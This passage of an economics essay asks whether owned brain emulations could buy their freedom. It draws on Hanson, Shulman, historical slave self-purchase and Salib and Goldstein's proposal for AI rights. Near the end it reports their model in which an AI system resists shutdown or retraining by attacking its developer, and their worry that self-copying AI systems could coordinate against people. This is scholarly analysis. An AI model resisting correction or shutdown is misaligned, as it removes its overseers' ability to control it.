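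Relatives often helped slaves to buy their freedom, and copies of one person might be closer than relatives. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects its members to trust one another more than identical twins do, and to borrow money and answer for debts together. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) goes further and argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

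Neither argument shows that owned copies would save for one another. An owner choosing which copies to keep might favour those loyal to him. A newly freed copy would also have good reason to stop paying into the fund and spend her money on learning a new trade.

Even if all of them paid faithfully, the result would depend on what they bought. Suppose each of the hundred accountants can save 5 a year. Together they save 500 a year, enough to buy one release at the full price. After 25 years, 25 of them are free and the owner has received 12,500. If he has replaced each one who left, he still owns a hundred accountants.

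They could instead leave the money to grow. If they can lend it at 10 percent, the fund reaches 50,000 in a little over 25 years. That is what the hundred are worth to the owner, so it might buy all of them out at once, along with their stored states and the right to make more copies. But the fund would have to stay out of his reach all that time, and few slaves in any of the societies described earlier had savings that safe. Every year until then, the accountants would also have to turn down a release that could have gone to any one of them.

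If the owner kept the right to make copies, freed copies could make things worse by buying others out. Once he learned that freed accountants would pay 500 to free another, he could start new copies for 1 each to sell them. Larger gifts from the freed copies would give him reason to make more.

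## Wages: whether an emulated worker could save her price

Each of the hundred accountants could save 5 a year because she earned 50 a year more than she cost to run. The 50 was invented, and is perhaps too high. Economists who write about emulations expect this margin to be small, because people can keep adding copies until the pay barely covers the hardware.

### Why copying lowers pay

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagined an "upload", his word then for an emulation, who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy would start with nothing. If the lawyer doesn't care either way about having more people like her around, her only question is whether the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If so, she agrees, and has the same reason to agree to the next copy. Each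 new lawyer slightly lowers the pay for legal work, and she stops agreeing when it has fallen to the least she thinks a copy should live on.

Lawyers who want more than this can't keep pay up by refusing to copy themselves. One capable lawyer who would accept low pay can fill most of the jobs with her copies, and the others lose their work even though there are now more lawyers than before. This argument holds only if there are too many workers willing to accept low pay for them to collude on asking for more.

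Few productive people today would work for the bare cost of staying alive. Hanson thought investors would look for those who would, "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they were the most likely to repay a loan. Their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. Pay would stop falling only when a further cut would reduce a worker's output so much that she could not cover even her reduced costs.

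An owner could reach that point sooner. The free lawyer's minimum matters because she must agree to be copied, but an owner can copy his worker without her agreement.

Caplan rejects much of Hanson's book but accepts this part. On his Econlib blog, he described a conversation in which he and Hanson came to "near-complete agreement" that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence in general. It adds that the extra workers push wages down unless other capital or technology improves fast enough to offset them, a condition that also applies to emulations.

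### How far above running cost

Hanson estimates that once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In his *Book review* of *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey asked whether "near subsistence" meant 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and said the difference felt important to him. A commenter under the review, evidently Hanson, conceded that the book should have been clearer and guessed that 10 percent would be typical, with some variation between individuals.

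A worker who costs 10 dollars a year to run would have 30 dollars a year left to save if she earned four times her cost, but only 1 dollar at Hanson's guess and 10 cents at McCluskey's lower figure.

Skill would help an emulated worker less than it helped slaves in Rome or Havana. In a passage that Econlib quotes from the book, Hanson argues that the most able emulations can be as plentiful as any other, so most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy disappears. Employers today hire fewer lawyers than janitors partly because lawyers cost more. In his scenario the two cost about the same, so employers hire more lawyers.

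Some workers could still earn well above their cost. Hanson expected some trained labour to sell for much more than the cost of running another copy, as software does now, because whoever paid for the expensive training has to recover the money. A family of copies might let one member decide how many more to make. A law might limit copying, or give a person rights over her persona so that nobody else could sell her work. Pay would also take time to fall, because new workers have to learn each job from people already doing it, so someone who began early might save a good deal before the rest arrived.

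These exceptions all depend on keeping copies scarce. If the worker has an owner, the owner decides how many copies to make and keeps the extra pay unless he chooses to share it.

### How long she would have to save

Suppose the owner asks for the full value of the worker's future margin, as if he could not replace her. If her margin is 1 dollar a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, her price is 10 dollars. If he lets her keep half the margin, 50 cents a year, and her savings earn no interest, she needs 20 years to save it.

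In general, the price is the yearly margin divided by the interest rate *r*. If she keeps a share *k* of the margin, the number of years she needs is

1 / (*k* × *r*).

The size of the margin doesn't affect how long she has to save. A worker who earns ten times as much above her cost can save ten times as fast, but her price is also ten times as high. If the owner leaves her a quarter of the margin instead of half, she needs 40 years.

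Twenty years is close to the 19 to 24 that an unskilled Roman slave would have needed on Diocletian's official figures if he kept a quarter of his wage. It is much longer than we would expect from the price of Valentina Travieso, the Havana woman who asked for coartación. Her owner had paid 600 pesos for her and took 17 a month from her wages, so her price was about three years of what she brought him, while the emulation's is ten. Buyers in Cuba presumably paid less relative to earnings because a slave could die and because slavery itself might end. An emulation doesn't catch tuberculosis, which improves her prospects but also raises her price.

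A freed slave also left with her own body. A freed emulation needs a machine, and if she can't rent one she has to buy it. Suppose a machine costs as much as three years of running her. This time the margin matters a great deal:

| Margin, as a share of running cost | Years to save for release | Further years for the machine | Total | Total if her savings earn 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 600 | 620 | 43 |
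| 10% | 20 | 60 | 80 | 23 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| 300% | 20 | 2 | 22 | 12 |

At a margin of 1 percent, nearly all of what she earns over the 620 years pays for the machine she runs on. Interest would help her more than a raise. A worker with a 1 percent margin whose savings compound buys her freedom in 43 years, well before one with a 10 percent margin whose savings earn no interest.

She could also settle for a slower machine. Hanson takes the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to her speed, so a machine that ran her a tenth as fast would cost about a tenth as much. At a margin of 10 percent, she could save for it in six years instead of 60. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson notes that poor emulations could slow down and stay free, and he expects this to keep some of them out of slavery. Slowing down might also help some get out, if employers had work for slow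 emulations.

### Speed and growth

These are all calendar years, and an emulation might run much faster than her owner. If she runs at 100 times human speed, she costs about 100 times as much a year to run, and her margin and price rise in proportion. She therefore still needs 20 calendar years to buy her release, but she would experience them as 2,000 years. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson expects to be typical, she would experience them as 20,000.

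A promise that distant is unlikely to make anyone work harder, so an owner would have little reason to make it. The delay would be worst for managers, who run faster than most workers and are among those an owner would most need to reward.

An emulated worker would probably not stay productive for ever. Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible as they gain experience and to lose out to younger ones within a few centuries of their own time. At 100 times human speed, 300 years of experience take three calendar years, and an owner who expected her to be finished by then could not claim to be losing her income for ever. If he asks only for the margin she would still have brought him, ignoring interest, a worker who keeps half her margin can buy her freedom after two calendar years. By then she has saved one year's margin, which is what he would get from her in the third year. She has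 200 years of experience and 100 years of work left.

Much faster economic growth would also shorten the wait. According to Econlib, Hanson chose a doubling time of one month for the emulation economy. One reason is that a 3D printer can already make about half its own parts in three days, which suggests to him that today's manufacturing could copy itself within weeks or months. If interest rates kept up with that growth, they would be about 100 percent a month, and the right to collect a worker's margin forever would be worth no more than one month's margin. A worker who kept half her margin could save that in two months, which would feel like 17 years at 100 times human speed and 167 years at 1,000 times.

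Caplan calls this growth rate the book's "single craziest claim". He points to zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. If he is right, interest rates would probably stay much closer to today's, and the figure of 20 years would still hold.

The calculation also assumes that her margin stays constant. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models an economy in which machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive and later replace them, after which wages can fall as fast as computer prices. If an emulation's pay and running cost fell together, her margin might stay the same as a percentage but shrink in dollars, and she might never be able to pay a price fixed in dollars. Suppose the price is ten times her first year's margin, she keeps half of each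 year's margin, and the margin shrinks by 10 percent a year. Without interest, her total savings would never exceed five times her first year's margin, or half her price. Coartados had a smaller version of this problem when they paid so slowly that their market value fell below the figure in the deed.

### Starting life with a loan

Hanson's lawyer could make a copy who was free from the start but owed the price of her brain and body. The lawyer might still agree to be copied if she expected the copy's pay to cover the repayments and leave enough to live on. The lender could be the lawyer herself. Whoever made the loan might also share the risk, more like an investor.

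A copy would get her machine much sooner by borrowing than by saving. Suppose again that the machine costs three years' running cost, and that half of the running cost is normally hardware rent, as Hanson supposes, and the rest is energy and cooling. A copy who has bought a machine on credit pays no rent, so she can put that half and her whole margin towards the loan. At 10 percent interest, she pays it off in a little over seven years if her margin is 10 percent, and in a little over nine if it is 1 percent. An owned worker saving for the same machine would need 60 or 600 years, because her earnings also have to cover the rent on her owner's machine, and he takes half of what is left.

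The advantage is smaller than it looks if machines wear out. At this rent, a landlord who had also borrowed at 10 percent would need nearly ten years to get his money back, so machines have to last at least that long for anyone to rent them out. If they last only that long, the copy with a 1 percent margin finishes paying for hers shortly before she needs a new one, so she is in effect still renting.

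With a 1 percent margin, interest of 17 percent or more would use up everything she can pay, and she would never get out of debt. The charge on Valentina's unpaid price came to 36 percent.

Being in debt still differs from having an owner, who can raise the payments at will, as Moses Grandy's did. A lender is owed a sum of money, which each repayment reduces. The indebted copy can also leave a bad employer, and her lender has no right to sell her or copy her again. She may remember agreeing to the loan, but it was the original who agreed, and the copy has to repay it without the belongings or the spouse that the original could go back to.

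Hanson writes that a copy who ran out of money would have to be "evicted" from her brain and body. Grandy could go on cutting timber when he was ill and still in debt for his freedom, because no creditor could switch him off. Hanson expected some emulations with a recent backup to mind eviction no more than forgetting a party where they had been drunk. But someone has to pay to restart the backup, and the evicted copy has no money.

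Hanson also suggested that lenders might refuse anyone whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole family of copies together. Either rule would make loans safer and probably cheaper, but it would also let an emulation's past selves and near-twins ruin her credit. That risk might be greater for an emulation who had been copied many times against her will.

### Why better pay could mean more slavery

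In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson warns that a minimum wage, the seemingly obvious remedy if low pay keeps workers from saving, could make slavery worse. He starts from a 2006 piece on Russian serfdom by the economist Paul Krugman, who argued that nobody gains by enslaving a man unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. By 1300 Europe was so crowded that wages were near that cost, and serfdom there had died out "from lack of interest". In sixteenth-century Russia, gunpowder made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened rich land to farmers. Labour became scarce, and the ruling class tied the peasants down to keep wages from rising.

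In Hanson's example, an emulation costs 10 dollars a year to run and might earn 100 if a law kept wages high or copying rare. Because hidden copies would be very hard to find, he recommends letting wages fall until holding a slave brings almost no profit.

The American South, where owners freed fewer people after slave imports ended in 1808, offers some support for Krugman's reasoning.

The 100-dollar wage helps the worker save. If her owner asks for 900 dollars (ten years of her margin) and lets her keep 45 dollars a year, she still needs 20 years to buy her release, but she can save enough for a 30-dollar machine in eight months. Her gain in savings is small, though, compared with her owner's incentive to keep her or a hidden copy of her, which is 90 dollars a year.

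At a wage of 10 dollars and 10 cents, her release costs one dollar under the same formula, so the owner has almost no reason to refuse it. But she also needs 30 dollars for the machine, and she can save only 5 cents a year towards it. Hanson's remedy would therefore weaken the owner's motive for holding her, but it would also leave her almost no money to leave with. She would have to find a landlord willing to rent to her, or a lender.

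Low wages would also weaken the motive for enslaving emulations less than Hanson claims. Comparing a free worker's wage with her running cost assumes that an owner would get the same work out of her. Hanson expects free emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. An owner who made his emulations work 16 hours would get a third more work from the same machine, if the longer day didn't make them careless. That extra work could be worth far more to him than a margin of 1 or 10 percent, and he would still gain it after wages had fallen to cost. Longer days would best suit dull work that he could easily measure.

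But owning people also costs money. A commenter on Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* supposed that emulations earned 0.1 percent more than they cost, so that spending another 0.1 percent on watching them would erase the profit. The same commenter thought that even a slight preference among customers for free labour would make slavery unprofitable, because free labour would cost a buyer only 101 dollars instead of 100. Slave-grown cotton still sold in the nineteenth century, though, when buyers had a similar choice.

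### When the owner is also employer, landlord and banker

Valentina hired herself out to people other than her owner, and Equiano sold his rum to strangers. An emulation might deal only with her owner. He could then decide what her work was worth, what to charge her for her machine, and whether her savings earned anything, and she could not change jobs, homes or banks. Hanson says of work in general that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a worker's position resembles that of a slave who keeps some of her earnings.

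Even if her price were fixed, her owner could make it take far longer to save. Suppose she earns 11 dollars a year, is charged 10 for the machine she runs on, and has a deed that promises her freedom for 10 dollars. If she keeps half of the 1-dollar margin, she needs 20 years. The next year the owner raises the machine charge to 10 dollars and 90 cents. Her margin falls to 10 cents, she keeps 5 of them, and at that rate she needs 200 years. He has not touched her savings or her price or broken any promise, and the higher charge only moves money between his own accounts. He could get the same result by crediting her with less for her work, since no outside customer has ever priced it.

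An owner who held a worker's savings could also refuse to pay interest on them, while having the use of the money himself. In the earlier table, the loss of interest alone raises the time she needs to buy her freedom from 43 years to 620, if she has the smallest margin and needs a machine.

Her owner would also control her speed. A worker with a fixed price would want to run fast. At ten times her old speed, she would earn ten times as much in a calendar year and could pay off in two years a price that would have taken 20. If her owner slowed her to a tenth of her old speed, paying it off would take 200 calendar years. She would experience only 20 years, but he would have her for all 200, and her price would not have risen to make up for the long delay, during which anything might happen to him, his company or the machine.

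Coartados could escape some of this by asking for *papel* and finding a new owner who would let them earn. An equivalent right would let an emulation move to another machine and work for someone else at a published rate. A rival's bid for her would then show what her work was worth. Competition would stop the owner from inventing her costs, though it would not raise her margin much if copies of her were plentiful.

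Without such a right, release might change very little. A freed emulation who could not afford a machine would have to rent one from the day she became free, most likely from the owner whose machine she was already running on. He could charge a rent that took her whole margin, and evict her if she fell behind. Equiano also kept working for Robert King after buying his freedom from him, but he could sleep elsewhere, and he eventually sailed away.

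## Memory: whose payments count after a restart

James Grandy took Moses Grandy's 600 dollars and then sold him anyway, but he could not have offered him the same bargain again, because Moses remembered. An owner of emulations could break a promise and make it again to the same worker. He could erase her memory of a payment, restart her from a state saved before the bargain, or mislead her about the date or her pay.

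### Erasing, restarting and deceiving

Erasing a single memory may be the hardest of these. Hanson assumes in his book that people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise an emulation usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. If he is right, an owner might be unable to remove a worker's memory of one payment and leave the rest of her mind intact. She would also notice the gap. Suppose she saves 5,000 over a year and pays it to her owner in December. If she forgets only the payment, she will still remember the year of saving and want to know where the money went.

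A restart removes both the saving and the payment, and the owner can do it without understanding the brain. Employers would also have ordinary reasons to restart emulations. Shulman describes an employer who saves an emulation regularly, finds the moment when she works best, and starts a copy from that moment whenever a short task comes up. When the copy finishes, he deletes her and gives the machine to a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, since no copy would be tired, bored or asleep. For a longer job, the employer would let her learn what she needed, save her again, and make copies from that point.

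Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs". A spur starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires by the close of that day. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but anyone who uses them gives up what they might have learned from the task.

If an owner used a worker only in this way, she could not start buying her freedom. No copy would last long enough to save anything, and the stored state they all came from would contain no memory of the work. Some emulations might not mind ending after each task, but Shulman thinks that those who care mainly about their own survival would rather escape.

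Shulman also gives a case in which forgetting helps people trust each other. If treaty inspectors regularly went back to a saved state, a country could let them in without fearing that they would pass on what they had seen. A law against all restarts would therefore forbid useful practices along with the cheating.

An owner who restarted a worker to cheat her would usually have to deceive her too. If she thinks she made her bargain yesterday, but the news is from nine years later, she will ask why. He could say he had kept her in storage, or show her a false date. If she runs at 1,000 times human speed, nine years of her life take just over three calendar days, so he has only those few days to hide. In "Lena", a short story published online by qntm in 2021, operators get the most willing work from a copied brain by falsely telling him that the date is soon after his scan, when he would still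 be keen to help. An owner could similarly deceive a worker about her pay by showing her a balance in an account that did not exist, which she would discover only when she tried to spend the money.

Hanson expects emulations to sometimes agree to enter simulations they cannot tell from reality, and he expects anyone in an odd situation to suspect a test and behave loyally. An owned worker who noticed a gap in her records might also suspect a test and say nothing. Shulman mentions staged situations as a way to learn where copies' loyalties lie. An owner could use one to see how a copy reacts to a broken promise before breaking that promise for real.

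The kind of work an emulated worker did would limit how far her owner could deceive her. In his 1994 essay, Hanson points out that virtual worlds can be anything people like for leisure, but for real work they have to reflect the facts. An owner could change the dates on tax forms before a worker checked them, but he could not hide the date from a trader, who has to deal with today's prices.

### Nine years of payments

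Suppose a worker's price is 50,000. She has paid 5,000 a year for nine years and has one payment left. She is the only copy of herself, and the price includes her stored states and the right to copy her. The owner will therefore lose her work completely when she finishes paying. To avoid that, he restarts her from the state saved on the first day of the bargain.

He keeps the 45,000 and has a worker who believes she owes 50,000 and is willing to spend ten years earning it. He gives up the last 5,000 and everything she learned in nine years, which may include more than skill at her main task. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper about human workers, suggests that employers hire people for whole jobs partly because doing one task makes them better at related ones.

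Losing the worker's experience in a restart does little to keep her owner honest, because he would also lose it by freeing her. If he freed her, he could spend her payments on another beginner, but a restart gives him one for almost nothing. Her experience matters more if he is choosing between a restart and an open refusal like James Grandy's. Refusing would let him keep an experienced worker, but she would no longer believe him and he would have to rely on threats.

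The figures in the next table are invented and ignore interest. A beginner who hopes for freedom produces 10,000 a year above her running cost, and all of it goes to the owner as profit or instalments. Her output rises evenly for nine years and then levels off. Where her effort is hard to monitor, she produces only 70 percent as much under threat as she does when she hopes for freedom.

| Job | Gain from nine years' experience | Output under threats, compared with hope | Next nine years after a restart | Next nine years after an open refusal |
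|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking forms | 5% | 100% | 92,250 | 94,500 |
| Selling by telephone | 20% | 70% | 99,000 | 75,600 |
| Managing long projects | 200% | 70% | 180,000 | 189,000 |

For the form checker's owner, the two choices are worth nearly the same, and he can measure her work so easily that he had little reason to promise her freedom. The manager's experience is worth slightly more to her owner than her hope of freedom. Restarting a worker from her first day is most profitable in jobs like selling, which are hard to monitor but quick to learn.

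Restarting the manager from her first day is wasteful, though. The owner could instead restart her from the beginning of the ninth year, when she would remember having paid 40,000 and expect to be free in two years. At the end of the year she would pay another 5,000, and he would send her back again. She would lose only one year's experience at a time and would produce 260,000 over nine years, far more than under either choice in the table. He could also train her fully, save her, and make the promise only afterwards. Each restart would then give him a trained worker who had paid nothing. Either method could make restarts profitable in most jobs where effort is hard to watch.

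The manager would have some protection because other people would remember the missing year. Her team would mention a project she had never heard of, and a client would expect her to know what they had agreed. The telephone seller would have less of this protection, because most of the calls are with strangers. A worker's knowledge could also go out of date if the owner kept resetting her to an earlier state. Hanson expects emulations running slower than about 1,000 times human speed to see their jobs change before their careers end.

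### Two copies and one fund

Copying raises a difficulty even if the owner is honest. Suppose the same worker has paid 25,000 after five years and still owes 25,000 when the owner makes a second copy of her. Both copies remember making the payments. If the money were savings in an outside bank, the bank would still owe only 25,000 in total. But credit towards her price is a promise by the owner, and a court could make him keep that promise to both copies.

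| Rule | Credit towards the price | What the two still owe in total | What the owner would be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has all of it | 25,000 each | 50,000 | Copy only from states saved before she began paying |
| Each has half | 12,500 each | 75,000 | Copy workers who have nearly finished paying |
| One has all of it | 25,000 and nothing | 75,000 | Give the credit to the copy he values less |
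| Neither has any | Nothing | 100,000 | Copy anyone who has begun to pay, then end the first copy |

Dividing the credit among copies would let an owner reduce each copy's share almost to nothing, even though the division looks fair. A worker who had paid 45,000 of a 50,000 price would owe 5,000. If the owner then ran a hundred copies of her, each would have 450 in credit and owe 49,550.

Crediting all the payments to one of the two workers follows Hanson's example of a contract lawyer, who keeps her belongings while her copy starts with nothing. That is reasonable for the lawyer, who agrees to be copied and can give the copy something if she likes. An owned worker has no such choice, and her owner could decide which of the two to call the original. Cuban law gave the child of a coartada no share in what her mother had paid, but a child, unlike a copy, does not remember making the payments.

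Giving each copy full credit protects a saver best, because the person who decides to make the copy bears the cost. Hanson raises a similar question about crime and suggests that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did, with insurance to spread the cost of fines. If a court made every copy liable for one copy's debts, it would find it hard to explain why they should not also share her credit.

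### Credit for payments she cannot remember

The restarted worker has a weaker claim than either of those two, because she does not remember paying anything. Her owner could argue that the woman who paid him 45,000 no longer exists and that the restarted worker has paid him nothing. If courts accepted that only remembered payments count, every restart would cancel his obligation.

Philosophers disagree about who survives copying. Shulman cites Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions, rather than identity itself. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. Shulman notes that the question covered only someone's later selves.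 The restarted worker and the woman who paid both began as the same first-day record, so they are more like sisters than earlier and later selves of one person.

A court could avoid the question by treating the restarted worker as an heir. Heirs regularly receive money they did not earn, and Brazil's law of 1871 let a slave's savings pass to her family. But inheritance normally requires a death. Since a slow emulation costs little to run, an owner could keep running the worker who had made the payments at a very low speed, say that she was alive and still had her credit, and start her replacement with none.

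Another rule would credit her payments to every copy started from any earlier state of the woman who paid. The owner could then gain nothing by keeping her alive. But if he already had a hundred workers started from the first-day record, one worker's payments would bring all of them within 5,000 of freedom. An owner who expected this would refuse instalments and insist on the whole price at once, which few workers could safely save.

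A court could also treat the restart as cancelling the bargain and order the owner to pay the restarted worker the 45,000. He would no longer profit from her payments, although he would have had her work, and the use of the money for up to nine years. She could offer him most of the price again the next morning, but he might refuse a second bargain unless the law required him to accept.

### What the owner could not easily hide

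An owner who often restarted workers would have trouble keeping it secret from other workers. Hanson expects emulations to watch older copies in the same job to see what their own lives will be like. If no older copy leaves free, a younger one has reason to doubt the promise of freedom. She might also doubt that today is the first day of her bargain, since it would look the same if she had already lived through it many times. This doubt would hurt honest owners too, because their workers could not tell them from dishonest ones. But a bad reputation spreads only if workers can talk to each other, and an owner who ran all their machines could keep them apart.

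Other people's records are harder for an owner to control. A bank that had passed on nine payments would still have them in its books after the restart. But the worker would not know to ask the bank about them, so someone else would have to notice. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of when they were copied, and to keep sound and video recordings of their lives. An owned worker might have both, but they would be stored on her owner's machines.

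The owner's archive could be the best evidence against him. Hanson thinks courts could use archived copies to find out what someone had known or intended. If a court started a copy of the worker from a record made late in the ninth year, she could tell the judge what she had paid. Her word would not be conclusive, because the owner might have staged a scene in which he gave the money back, and she would describe it in good faith. But to be safe, he would have to erase almost all of her records, and at one for every five minutes of her time, nine years would leave nearly a million. He would also lose her experience by erasing them. If he kept one ninth-year record in case he needed a skilled manager again, a copy started from it would remember paying him 45,000.

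## What a workable right of self-purchase would require

Moses Grandy's owners could raise his price, take his payments and sell him anyway. An owner of emulations could do all of this and could also make the worker forget that she had paid. A law that let her buy her freedom would have to transfer these powers from the owner to other people. Slave societies transferred some of them, but they never had to control saved copies of a person or inspect the machine she ran on.

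### Savings, price, court and register

From 1865, síndicos' offices in Cuba had to send slaves' savings to the municipal treasury. An emulation would likewise need an outside bank to hold her savings. Her customers should pay the bank directly, because an owner who received her wages first could pass on less than she earned. The bank should also regularly send an official to tell her the balance, in case a restart has made her forget the account. It should not rely on letters, because the owner could block them.

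Cuban appraisers set a slave's price at what she would fetch in a sale, which would have been much the same as what her owner would lose by freeing her. For the emulated accountant in the earlier example, who brings in 50 a year above her running cost, the two figures differ widely. A buyer with no right to copy her might pay 500, but an owner who can start a replacement loses about 1. The law would have to specify which figure valuers should use. If the owner may charge only for his loss, he has to release her for next to nothing. If she also wants the right to make copies of herself, his loss depends on how many copies he is running, and valuers would have to inspect his records to work it out.

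The first valuation should set a maximum price for the worker's freedom, and she should be able to ask for a new valuation later. Otherwise, if pay in her trade fell every year, a price fixed in dollars could become unaffordable.

Valentina Travieso waited about two years for a judge to rule on her claim. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the same wait as about 2,000 years, and her owner could restart her on the first day so that she forgot her complaint. An official like the síndico would therefore need the power to bring a case without her asking. The court could pause her until the hearing so that she experienced no delay, but her owner could use another copy in the meantime and would have no reason to hurry. A small yearly fee on every copy could pay for full-time officials, which Cuba never had.

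A deed that gave only the accountant's name could apply to a hundred copies of her, so a public register would need an entry for each running copy, showing when she started, which stored state she came from, which machine she runs on and whether she is free. Brazil freed slaves whose owners failed to register them. A similar rule would give an owner of emulations a reason to list every copy, and an unlisted copy would be free without having to prove anything.

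### Who holds the stored states

Anyone with a saved state of a free emulation can start another copy of her and put that copy to work. The law could require owners to deposit every saved state with a licensed keeper, encrypted so that opening it takes both the owner's key and the keeper's. If an owner wanted to restart a worker from a state saved before she agreed to buy her freedom, the keeper would refuse unless the new copy received credit for the payments made since. When a worker bought her saved states, the keeper would erase them or hand them to her.

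Encryption protects a record in storage, but not a worker while she is running. An ordinary computer has to hold her in readable form to run her, so whoever controls that computer could copy her then.

### What runs on the owner's machines

The simplest safeguard is to run the worker on an independent host's machines instead of the owner's. The owner would pay the host, which would report every start, stop and copy to the register. Inspectors could watch a few large hosts more easily than thousands of owners. Like a guarantor at Delphi, the host could be liable, in this case for any copy that leaked from its machines.

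None of this would reveal a copy running on a computer in someone's basement. In Hanson's example, a hidden copy costs 10 dollars a year to run and earns 100. If inspectors find one hidden copy in twenty each year, the fine must exceed 1,800 dollars per copy to make hiding one unprofitable on average. If competition has cut her earnings to 11 dollars, a fine of just over 20 dollars is enough. Inspectors could also compare the work a firm sells with the number of copies it has registered, since a hidden copy earns nothing until somebody buys what she produces.

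### Rights for AI systems

The closest published proposal would give legal rights to AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems as capable and independent as people should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. They point out that under present law a company may take whatever its AI system earns from a bargain, even if it promised to share the proceeds. The judges who heard Moses Grandy's case took the same view of his earnings.

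Their main concern is violence. A company gains by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals differ from its own, so the system has a reason to resist. In their model, each side gets 1,000 points if both attack and 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein think trade could change this. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 points to each side, and either can sue if the other cheats. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking.

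The calculation ignores interest. They say including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but it could matter more than that. At 10 percent a year, an endless series of weekly exchanges worth 3 points each is worth only about 1,600 points today, so attacking would still yield more. Daily exchanges would be worth about 11,500. They call their numbers schematic, but peace in this model depends on trade being frequent or valuable enough.

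Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a companion paper, makes an argument closer to the economics of self-purchase. Workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent anything. Their owners also keep them out of jobs where they would be more useful, such as research for a rival company. The post cites estimates that ending serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by between 39 and 86 percent and its GDP by nearly 18 percent. It concedes that unfree labour was often immensely profitable for owners, which helps explain why such systems lasted so long.

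The claim about effort is too broad, since many historians now think American slaves may often have produced more than free workers. The post also claims that AI systems are harder to watch and punish than people. That would be true of emulations only in some jobs, so the argument from effort supports freeing a manager much more than a worker who checks forms.

### A share of revenue instead of a price

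In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of his podcast, Filan objected to Salib that companies would have little reason to build AI systems that kept everything they earned. He compared the proposal to demands that companies publish every model they train, which sound friendly to AI but would discourage anyone from paying to train models. He added that listeners who are afraid of AI might see this as a benefit.

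Salib agreed that if a law simply gave capable systems rights, companies would avoid building them or move abroad. He proposed instead that the system owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until the investors have made a fixed multiple of what they put in. He suggested a hundredfold return, comparing it with OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which he said did not seem to have deterred anyone.

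Under Salib's plan, unlike coartación, the system would be free while it was still paying. It would pay a share of its revenue, so it would owe less in a bad year, whereas Valentina's first valuation would have cost her nine reales a day however little she earned. One advantage of a fixed charge is that the worker keeps any extra money she makes. Filan observed that a share of revenue works like a tax on every deal, though a cap on the total would eventually end it.

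Suppose the accountant costs 50 a year to run and earns 100. A 15 percent share takes 15 and leaves her 35 after running costs. If the cap is 500, her price in the earlier example, she finishes paying after about 33 years. An owned worker would remain a slave until she had saved the full 500, which would take only 20 years if she set aside half her margin.

At 10 percent interest, the accountant's payments are worth about 144 to her maker on the day she starts, while owning her would be worth 500. If he expects to run 1,000 copies, the payments are worth 144,000 and ownership 500,000. With only the payments, he would still fund a brain scan that cost 100,000 but not one that cost 300,000. Filan's objection therefore holds for the more expensive projects, unless freedom makes the workers several times as productive.

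A share of revenue could also ruin a badly paid worker. If an emulation costs 10 dollars a year to run and earns 11, a 15 percent share would be 1.65 dollars, but she would have only 1 dollar left to pay it. To afford that share, she would have to earn about 18 percent more than her running cost, and Hanson guessed that a typical margin would be 10 percent. The law could base the payment on her margin instead, but someone would then have to check her costs.

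Salib also suggests that an AI system choosing in advance would rather come into existence and repay the cost than not exist. The same reasoning would justify almost any debt that left life worth living, so it doesn't help set the cap. Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to a loan before her copy starts, which is somewhat better evidence of consent.

### Where emulations differ

Filan asked Salib whether a company could free an AI system and keep training a saved copy of it. Salib thought this would not directly interfere with the freed system's plans, though the system might object to a more capable competitor. If a company freed an emulated worker this way, it would keep her stored states, so a copy who remembered the same life would still have an owner.

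Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights from AI systems, including the right to copy themselves without oversight, because they fear the copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them. The same fear applies to emulations, but a law that stopped only the workers from copying themselves would leave their owner free to make as many copies as he liked.

They would also deny AI systems broad rights to privacy, because people need to know what the systems can do. Inspectors would need to see which emulations were running, but that does not require letting an owner read a worker's messages or bank records.

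A larger difference is the reason for granting rights. Salib and Goldstein want to protect people from systems that have their own goals, can plan strategically and are strong enough to be dangerous. If Caplan is right that owners would copy the most docile workers, those emulations would pose little threat, and human safety would give a state no reason to free them. The emulations' claim to freedom would have to rest on their own interests, which Salib said his and Goldstein's article leaves aside.

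Filan also asked whether one AI system is the trained model or each separate conversation with it. Salib had no settled answer and would draw the line wherever it made contracts and property work best. He noted that the law used to treat a household's property as the father's. Emulations are easier to count, because each running copy has her own continuous memory. But if a court treated a hundred emulated accountants as one household, one of them could spend what the others had saved.

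### A peculium for robots

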